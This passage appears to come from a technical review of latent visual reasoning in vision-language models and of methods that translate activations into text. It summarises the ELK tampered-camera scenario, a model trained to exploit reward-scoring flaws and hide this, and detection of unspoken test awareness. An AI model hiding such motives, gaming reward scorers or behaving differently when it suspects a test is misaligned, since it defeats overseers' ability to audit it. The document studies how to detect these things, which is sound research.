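This is better evidence against the first link than the similarity scores, because here the model did use its latent tokens when they were good. The tokens it generated itself were also no closer to the right oracle tokens than chance would predict. Part of the problem may be that errors build up, as they do in the rollouts of learned simulators. When the researchers gave LVR the first few oracle tokens, its later tokens were slightly closer to their targets.

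### Keeping only the markers

Models trained to produce latent tokens often beat ordinary VLMs, which is odd if the tokens contain so little. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the gains by separating the latent block into three parts: the vectors, which they call slots; the markers around them; and the format, meaning the block's presence, position and length.

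They studied Monet, ILVR and their own model, MVH, at two training stages each. They designed MVH to give the slots the best chance of storing a picture. Half of its training targets summarise regions of the image, and half represent details relevant to the question. MVH's slots varied more between examples than Monet's, with an average similarity of 0.68 compared with 0.96 or more.

Even so, replacing the slots' contents changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points in any of the six versions. In another test, the researchers blanked out the image and inserted the slots the model had produced when it could see the image. On the questions they used, MVH scored 84.5% with the image, 22.8% without it and 27.6% with the inserted slots, which recovered only 7.8% of the accuracy lost by removing the image.

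They also moved slots from one question to another, sometimes between two questions about the same image. The models then gave the other question's answer in only 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, which Guo and colleagues note is below the chance rate of 25%. Chance is the wrong baseline because a model that still has its own image will usually answer its own question correctly, so it would rarely give the other answer anyway. A better comparison would be how often the model gave that answer before the swap.

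The models answered some questions correctly with the full latent block and wrongly without it. When the researchers kept the block's two markers but removed everything between them, most versions of MVH and ILVR still answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly. Monet after reinforcement learning was an exception.

Guo and colleagues describe this as preserving most of the gain, but they measure that gain against the same model with its latent block removed. A model that has learned to open a latent block may break down without one. That seems to have happened on TextVQA, which has 5,000 validation questions about text in photographs. MVH answered 3,624 of them correctly only with the block, so removing it made the model fail on most of the questions it could normally answer. The markers recovered 99.6% of those 3,624, but much of this recovery only undid the damage from removing the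 block. The benefit over ordinary training was far smaller. Before reinforcement learning, MVH averaged 67.8% on the four main benchmarks, compared with 65.8% for a VLM trained without latent tokens.

Setting the markers' vectors to zero lowered average accuracy by 58.5 points in the first stage of MVH and 65.1 in the first stage of ILVR. On V\*, both models then kept opening new latent blocks without stopping in nearly every run. The markers seem to control when these models enter and leave a latent block, so zeroing them disrupts that control rather than any stored picture. In Monet and the second stage of ILVR, zeroing them lowered accuracy by at most two points.

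In MVH and ILVR, attention to the image was also more concentrated during the latent block than during the answer. The block might therefore help by directing attention to the right part of the picture. But imposing the same attention pattern directly on the model was not reliably better than imposing an equally narrow focus on random places.

The slots might still help by giving the model extra steps of computation. These steps can't be essential in general, since Viveiros and colleagues skipped the block entirely in several models with little loss in performance.

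### Learning to rotate a shape

WM-VLM, a model by Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), gets much better results on Tetris-like puzzles modelled on those of Viveiros and colleagues. It alternates between describing an action, such as a rotation, in words and generating the image features of the scene after that action. A separate four-layer branch generates these features from random noise, much as a diffusion model does, and can use the main VLM's activations.

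Zha and colleagues trained the model in two stages. First they froze the VLM and trained the new branch to predict the next visual state. Then they trained the VLM to answer using the states the branch generated, including its mistakes. Training everything together from the start failed.

The table compares WM-VLM with the same VLM trained to reason only in words. A generated state counts as matched if it is closer to the correct state for its own puzzle than to any other correct state.

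| Puzzles | Words only | WM-VLM | States matched | WM-VLM accuracy if matched | WM-VLM accuracy if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, like those in training | 48.3% | 87.5% | 96.5% | 89.4% | 35.7% |
| 2D, unlike those in training | 46.2% | 75.0% | 53.0% | 79.3% | 70.2% |
| 3D, familiar shapes | 71.8% | 91.0% | 65.8% | 99.2% | 75.2% |
| 3D, new shapes of familiar size | 44.5% | 66.3% | 20.8% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
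| 3D, new shapes or sizes | 55.5% | 71.8% | 13.4% | 86.6% | 69.5% |

On the first set of puzzles, nearly every generated state matches the right scene. Removing or corrupting the states reportedly reduces accuracy sharply, which supports the claim that the model uses them in its reasoning.

The last columns are harder to interpret. The 35.7% comes from only 14 puzzles, and some shapes may be easier both to rotate and to recognise. On the other sets, WM-VLM did well even when its state was not the closest match. A rough picture may be enough to choose between four options, or the model may get part of the answer in some other way.

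A drop after corruption can also mean that the model broke down, as Mirage did when its tokens were close to zero. For a more precise test with these puzzles, researchers could replace the generated state with a clean picture of the shape after the wrong rotation. If the model then chose the option showing that rotation, the picture's content must have determined the answer.

### Pictures that people can see

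Unified multimodal models can take the idea further by generating an actual image between steps of written reasoning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, write such reasoning as a sequence of pairs,

$$R = (r_1, o_1), (r_2, o_2), \dots, (r_H, o_H),$$

where $r_i$ is a step of reasoning in words and $o_i$ is the model's view of the world at that step. The view can be an image, a description such as a list of coordinates, or nothing at all if the model tracks the world only in its activations.

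They compared these options in BAGEL on seven tasks. Generated images helped significantly on tasks where the scene is hard to describe in words or where the model lacks the necessary verbal knowledge. The images gave no clear advantage on mazes or Sokoban, whose states are easy to write down. In the maze task, the researchers also found signs that BAGEL tracked the state without writing or drawing it.

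This fits the explanation from the Tetris puzzles, that a visual step helps when it supplies something the model can't easily get another way. But higher accuracy doesn't show that the model uses each picture. Learning to draw the intermediate scenes might improve its activations even if the drawings don't affect its answers, so a replacement test is still needed to show that it uses them. Generated images also don't always help. When Zha and colleagues trained BAGEL on their 2D puzzles, it scored 22.5%, no better than guessing, and on the 3D puzzles it failed to produce any images or answers.

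### Closing the other routes

Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, take a different approach and remove every other path from the image to the answer. Their model, CVRR, runs an ordinary VLM up to its 21st layer. By then the activations at the question's words already contain most of the useful information about the image. These activations form the first latent state, $h_1$. The model then applies one layer repeatedly:

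$$h_t = (1-\beta)\,h_{t-1} + \beta f(h_{t-1}, v),$$

where $v$ is the set of image activations, which stays fixed, $f$ is the repeated layer and $\beta$ controls the size of each update. The standard version stops at $h_4$. It then discards the image activations, so that only $h_4$ can carry information about the picture to the remaining layers.

CVRR scored 81.2% on V\*, slightly above the 79.6% of the VLM it was built from. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a broader test, it scored 46.7%, below the VLM's 50.8%. Park and colleagues retrained six earlier latent reasoning models, including LVR and Monet, under the same restriction. None scored above 39.8% on V\*, where a version of CVRR with no visual input scored 37.2%. So the earlier models' latent tokens could not replace the direct route, even after the models were trained without it.

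Swapping in the final state from an example with a different answer cut CVRR's accuracy on V\* from 81.2% to 14.0%, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that CVRR's design guarantees that the answer depends on this state. One of their later tests is also less informative than it appears. They swapped the final states between pairs of images that share a question, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%. Because the question is the same, the rest of the computation after the swap is identical to a normal run on the other image. If the two images have opposite answers, accuracy after the swap has to be 100 − 73.3 = 26.7%.

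CVRR's design doesn't guarantee the results for its repeated steps. A retrained CVRR without access to the image activations during those steps scored 12 points lower on V\*. When the researchers combined a first state from the wrong image with image activations from the right one, the repeated steps moved some answers back towards the correct one. The reverse combination made correct answers worse. Blocking the connection between the two nearly removed both effects.

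### What the models that use their steps do differently

| Model | Training target for the latent step | What the model receives in the latent block during training | Can the answer bypass the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVR, LanteRn | Features of a crop | Oracle tokens at first | Yes |
| Monet | Activations of a teacher that received a crop | Its own tokens | Yes |
| WM-VLM | Features of the scene after an action | Its own generated states in the second stage | Yes |
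| CVRR | None, only the right answer | Its own states | No |

WM-VLM shows that researchers don't have to close the direct route if the imagined step supplies something useful. But suitable puzzles aren't enough. Zha and colleagues also trained Mirage on their 2D puzzles, and it scored 47.8%, about the same as the VLM that reasoned only in words. Mirage generates its latent tokens one after another with the main network, whereas WM-VLM has a separate generator and learns to predict scenes before it learns to reason with them. Because the two models differ in all these ways, the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

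CVRR also differs in that it never predicts a new scene. Its latent state is a version of the question that the model repeatedly updates using the picture it already has. These updates could help it examine the picture more closely for a cup on a table, but its training doesn't teach it to predict where the cup would be after a push. Of the latent models here, only WM-VLM has both a training target that represents the result of an action and evidence that its own predictions of that result affect its answers.

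## Translating activations into natural language

Most of the readouts so far detect only what researchers chose to look for in advance. For example, a probe for the cup's position can't show that somebody has covered the camera. A decoder that writes sentences might be able to, and several groups have trained language models to describe another model's activations in words. These descriptions are easy to read but hard to check, for a reason that AI safety researchers had already described in 2021.

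### The tampered camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, receives camera footage and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the plan whose predicted footage people rate best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera keeps showing it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, but people watching the footage see nothing wrong.

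The proposed remedy is a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor's internal computation. It answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply reliable answers only for scenes they understand, so the reporter must learn from those scenes and generalise to the rest. Two kinds of reporter would fit the training data equally well. A direct translator converts the predictor's estimate into human terms, for example by finding the diamond's coordinates and checking whether they lie on the pedestal. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage.

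| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in view | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first two kinds of scene for training. The two reporters give the same answers on all of these scenes, so they have the same loss. If people label a few training scenes wrongly, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies their mistakes. More cameras would help only until the system found a plan that fooled those too.

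The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) still treats the problem as open, and points out that anyone who labels a description of an activation as true or false must either solve the problem or assume it doesn't arise. Researchers have mostly worked around it, either by planting the information themselves so that they know the right answer or by training decoders without labelled answers.

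### Planting the answer

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, planted the answer in an instruction. They gave the language model Llama-3-8B a prompt such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" and recorded its activations at layer 15. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the instruction, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The decoder was a copy of Llama. The researchers inserted the recorded activations $H$ at its layer 0, followed by the question $q$, and trained it to predict each word or word piece $a_t$ of the answer by minimising

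$$-\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid H, q, a_{<t}).$$

The dataset had 16,732 examples. In some of them, the researchers left out the activations for the instruction, because the decoder could otherwise learn just to read the instruction's words. The activations for the question still contain some information about the instruction, since the model attends back to it.

One test measured how well the decoder could recover facts, such as LeBron James's sport, from the activations for a phrase containing his name. Across six kinds of fact, it was right about 70% of the time, compared with 38% for linear probes and 32% for an earlier method that inserts activations into an untrained copy of the model. The comparison with probes favors the decoder because it is itself a language model and already has the information that LeBron James plays basketball. It only has to recover the name, whereas a linear probe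 has to find the sport in the activation. Another limitation is that the probe scores came from an earlier paper.

In the other, more informative test, Pan and colleagues secretly told the model to pretend to be a famous person, then gave the decoder only the activations from the user's message. For comparison, GPT-4 read the whole visible conversation. When all 25 candidates were scientists, the decoder's answers led to the right one 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4's reading did. With a more varied list, the lead was only 2.7 points. Scientists can be hard to tell apart from the conversation alone, since a reply about a codebreaker, for example, fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. The decoder conveyed information that the visible conversation did not settle. But the hidden instruction was part of the model's input, so the decoder may have recovered only the name in it,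 not how the model would act on it.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders of this kind on a wider mix of tasks and called them activation oracles. They added classification questions and a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle predicts the words around the recorded activations. Each addition improved results on tests far from the training data.

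Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, give the formula for the injection. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder positions, one for each recorded activation. If $r_k$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $k$ and $h_k$ is the activation from the model under study, the oracle continues with

$$\tilde r_k = r_k + s\,\lVert r_k\rVert\,\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k\rVert}.$$

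The added vector has the direction of $h_k$, and its length is the length of $r_k$ times a strength $s$, which is normally 1. An earlier version that overwrote $r_k$ made the activations at these positions grow enormously during training.

The most useful test of an oracle is whether it can name a secret word from another model's activations. Researchers fine-tune the other model to give hints about the word without ever writing it. They record its activations at the end of a prompt such as "Hint me", before it replies, and ask the oracle for the word. The word isn't in the prompt and the oracle hasn't had the same fine-tuning, so apart from lucky guesses, a right answer has to come from the activations. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on 20 secret words, and the oracles were right between 17% and 65% of the time. The choice of layer made a large difference. One oracle scored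 6% on activations from halfway through the model and 41% on activations from three-quarters of the way through.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a confound called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that text. Suppose a user writes that their dog has died, and researchers ask the oracle whether the model represents the user as sad. The oracle could recover the words about the dog and infer that the user is sad, even if the model didn't represent the user that way. The paper recommends better conversational training data, stronger injection, and activations from several layers and positions. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task that doesn't need labels.

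Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that further training can also make an oracle miss a concept that is still decodable from the activations.

### From activation to text and back

An oracle needs someone to ask the right question. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, removed that requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. Both try to reduce

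$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h),$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. Each training step works as follows:

1. Record activations from one layer of the original model and scale them to length 1.
2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of each one.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into a vector.
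4. Reward the verbalizer with $-\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$, so that it becomes more likely to write descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.
5. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to bring its vectors closer to the originals.

Nothing in this objective requires readable English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and afterwards penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

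$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2\right]},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. It works like the $R^2$ scores for probes. The initial training on summaries gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the full method reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

This partly avoids the vault problem, because nobody labels the answers and so the verbalizer has no human judgements to imitate directly. But the summaries used at the start are an outside reader's account of the text. The prompt for these summaries asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this brings unknown biases into the explanations. A verbalizer that starts by simulating an outside reader, and is penalized for moving away from that, might keep simulating one to some extent.

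### What Anthropic's tests found

The researchers ran five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain. The explanations became more informative as training went on in all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. For example, accuracy on one classification test rose from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The researchers also edited explanations to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed activations from the original and edited explanations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added the difference strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", but the edit worked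 cleanly only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd numbers more common than a random push did, even though the edit didn't mention any number. However, the behaviour was fragile and apparently didn't occur through Anthropic's public service.

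The main practical use of these explanations is to detect when a model represents a situation as a test without mentioning it. Researchers took explanations at 50 random positions in each reply and flagged the reply if any explanation referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that this flagged 26% of problems on a standard coding benchmark, 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, where the model never mentioned being tested, and under 1% of ordinary conversations. The percentages mean little by themselves because one reference in 50 explanations is enough to flag a reply, but the comparison with ordinary conversations is informative because the procedure was the same. The measure also rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed them away from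 it. It fell or stayed level when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic. In a simulated blackmail scenario, it missed cases in which the model had openly written that it might be in a test.

In another experiment, an AI auditor had to find out why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to hide this. Auditors with the autoencoder found the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data, while those with other tools found it in less than 3%.

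The second figure shows that the tool helps, but it is weaker evidence of a faithful readout. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about those flaws. One of the model's quirks involves chocolate in recipes, and the verbalizer might have produced the explanation from any activation on that topic, whether or not the activation encoded the motive. But explanations from an autoencoder trained at a later layer covered the individual quirks and not the flaws in scoring, so the explanations did depend on what was at each layer. A direct check would be to feed activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the same verbalizer.

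### The researchers' own reservations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that explanations often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they described general themes or recurred at neighbouring positions. The researchers therefore rely on themes and repeated claims, and check important findings by other methods. In one case, Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator rigged to return 492 and answered 491. The explanations suggested that it had already worked out the answer, and a separate causal analysis supported this.

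The accuracy figures cover only claims about the text, because nobody has an independent record of the model's "thinking". The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't encode, and the method can't show which part of an activation led to which part of an explanation. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation. This makes it impractical to describe every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

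Asking direct questions doesn't remove these problems. After the researchers retrained their verbalizers to answer questions, as oracles do, rewording the question shifted scores by around ten points in either direction. One of these oracles produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about the model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks.

### Identifying without describing

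Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training objective itself. They consider an explanation that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the first part alone. If so, researchers could delete the second part, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score much. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that the text is right about what the activation does.

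The experiment with "reward" and "penalty" seems to answer this, since editing the claim changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that it shows a causal link between the activation and the choice. But the edit would have worked whether the activation encoded a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. Similarly, an activation that merely encoded "this prompt looks artificial" would explain most of the evidence about tests. Their argument doesn't show that any particular explanation is false, and other methods confirmed several of Anthropic's. The argument matters most for hidden beliefs and goals, where researchers have the least independent evidence.

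Denamganaï expects a similar weakness, because training never requires a description to rule out a close but false alternative. A description that begins "a cup and a box on a kitchen table" could pick out the right scene from 1,000 varied ones even if it then put the cup on the wrong side of the box.

To test this, Denamganaï used one released autoencoder's own reconstructor to turn descriptions back into vectors, then checked which vector came closest to the true activation. The right description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat copies of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is compatible with either no ability to tell the original from the altered copies or a moderate one. The test also assumes that the verbalizer's original text is true,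 so some of the "true" descriptions probably contained errors. Even so, the difference between the two results is too large to come from noise alone.

### Checking one claim at a time

If a whole explanation can score well while single claims are wrong, researchers can test the claims separately. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time in explanations from an autoencoder for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Let $\tilde r(z)$ be the quality of the reconstruction from text $z$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and let $z_{\neg c}$ be the same text with claim $c$ changed to a false alternative. The claim counts as grounded if

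$$\tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}) > \tau$$

for some small threshold $\tau$. The explanations reconstructed well, with an average score of 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded.

This is a lower bound, perhaps a very loose one. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the test recovered that topic only 28% of the time. But specific facts were also much harder to decode with probes than the general topic, which suggests that many of the details were never in the activation and that the verbalizer supplied plausible ones.

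Grounding doesn't guarantee truth either. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories in which he knew every fact, and all five ordinary runs developed private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstructor because the two networks had settled on it as a signal. When Dingeto switched to a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's texts, reliance on this wording fell from 53–89% of cases to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The larger autoencoders show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations and translated them into French with little loss, and Denamganaï found that a rewrite by an unrelated model caused almost no loss.

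### Changing the reward or the model

Claim-level checks can show that an explanation is bad, but they don't produce a better one. Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but the verbalizer mostly learned to merge and repackage sentences, and the independent check showed no improvement.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the use of a single reconstructed vector. Suppose an activation has two numbers. One description fits activations at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best single guess for either description is the average, (0, 0). If the real activation is (1, 0), both guesses have the same error, even though the second description rules that activation out. Lek and colleagues therefore model all the activations compatible with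 a description, and reward the verbalizer when the real one is likely among them. Across three families of models, this kept the gains in useful information while limiting the growth of false claims and bad writing. The new reward distinguishes descriptions better, but the verbalizer could still be rewarded for a false claim about what an activation does if the claim picked out the right set of activations.

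In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that extensions to these autoencoders, such as using several layers and positions, reduced false claims and improved auditing results. Scores on all their tests improved early in training, but longer training could make some auditing scores worse, so better reconstruction appears to be an unreliable guide to when to stop training.

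Dingeto's preferred remedy changes the model that researchers want to read. While the model learns to predict text, small linear outputs attached to one layer learn to predict chosen facts, which pushes the model to keep those facts decodable in that layer. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared.

On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, newly trained probes detected the chosen words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, up from about 0.8. A new verbalizer's claims about those words were true only 44–46% of the time, so it often failed to convey information that was available. An independent probe separated the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. Such a probe can reliably check claims, but only about facts that someone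 chose before training, and for those facts the probe alone would often be enough. It can't verify the unexpected observations that make a free-text decoder attractive.

### Knowing when to trust an answer

A decoder that is often wrong would still be useful if it came with a good estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Torrielli and colleagues compared ways to get this estimate in the guessing game. The oracle's stated confidence was useless. In one example it was 100% for both the correct answer, "blue", and a wrong one, and for one oracle it was higher on average for wrong answers. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune this method.

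When the researchers could list the 20 possible words, having the oracle score each one worked even better. This more than doubled accuracy in the best case, partly because it ruled out generic answers such as "secret".

These estimates address the objection only where researchers already know some of the answers. In the guessing game, they can check a confidence of 75% by counting how often such answers are right. They can't do this for "the model believes that it is being tested". Repeated answers also come from the same oracle and the same activation, so an oracle with a systematic bias would repeat the same error and appear reliable.

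### More than the input text?

A language model that read the original text could do well on many tests of these decoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this is likely for all five of their main tests. A decoder adds something only if it reports what a reader couldn't work out from the text, and Denamganaï derives this condition formally.

Bersia and Gaintseva report that, in a guessing game, an ordinary oracle often recovered the secret word even when the model that had the word wrote deliberately uninformative text. Recovering it was harder when that model had been trained to refuse any question about the secret. Decoders can therefore convey more than the text does, at least for a single word that fine-tuning has strongly trained into the model.

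The evidence about tests is less clear. The verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6 and could presumably recognise a well-known benchmark itself if it recovered enough of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it is less able to draw such inferences because it receives only one activation. Their experiments with pushed activations show that it responds to something in the model's state, but not that this state was present in the unmodified runs. To separate these possibilities, researchers could give another copy of Opus 4.6 the text up to the same position and ask whether it looks like a test. The autoencoder would be most informative where its output disagreed with that copy's answer and matched the model's later behaviour.

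### Reading words instead of sentences

A more modest approach is to report which words an activation favours. Gurnee and colleagues did this with the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Huang and Wang describe the method and extend it to vision-language models (VLMs) in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026).

Where the logit lens applies the output layer straight to an activation $h$ from layer $\ell$, the Jacobian lens first multiplies $h$ by $J_\ell$, the layer's average effect on the final layer. Murphy and Brostow computed their word vectors from the same kind of matrix. The readout is

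$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}[J_\ell h]\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the model's final normalising step and $W_U$ contains the vector for each word in its vocabulary. There is no second language model to invent details, although the lens can still rank an irrelevant word highly.

Gurnee and colleagues use the lens to argue that language models have something like a global workspace. In neuroscience, the global workspace is the idea that the brain selects information from many parallel processes and makes it available to all of them. Huang and Wang use "conscious" only for functions of this kind and do not claim that the models have experiences.

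For VLMs, Huang and Wang build one lens for the image encoder and another for the language model. Both lenses rank the same vocabulary, so researchers can look for "bicycle" in a patch of a photo and again in the activation just before the answer. Image positions greatly outnumber text positions, so Huang and Wang give each type equal weight when they compute the average for the language model. Different photos also tended to produce the same top words, so they subtract the average activation for a set of ordinary photos.

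With these changes, objects, colours and materials were readable in the image activations. The question then affected which of them ranked highly just before the answer. The researchers could redirect answers that required several steps of reasoning by altering the activations along the directions for a concept, so the model does use some of the information the lens reveals. During training, concepts became readable early, but the model learned only later to select the ones relevant to a question. This may help explain why a VLM can encode the right colour and still give the wrong answer.

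Getting the same English word from both lenses doesn't prove that the internal formats match, because the lenses use different matrices and could translate different formats into the same word. The language model's lens is a better test of whether images and text share a format, since it applies the same matrix to image and text positions at each layer.

Ranking single words is also a poor way to read a scene. "Cup", "box" and "behind" could all rank highly whether the cup was behind the box or the box was behind the cup. Reading individual patches would help only with objects visible to the camera.
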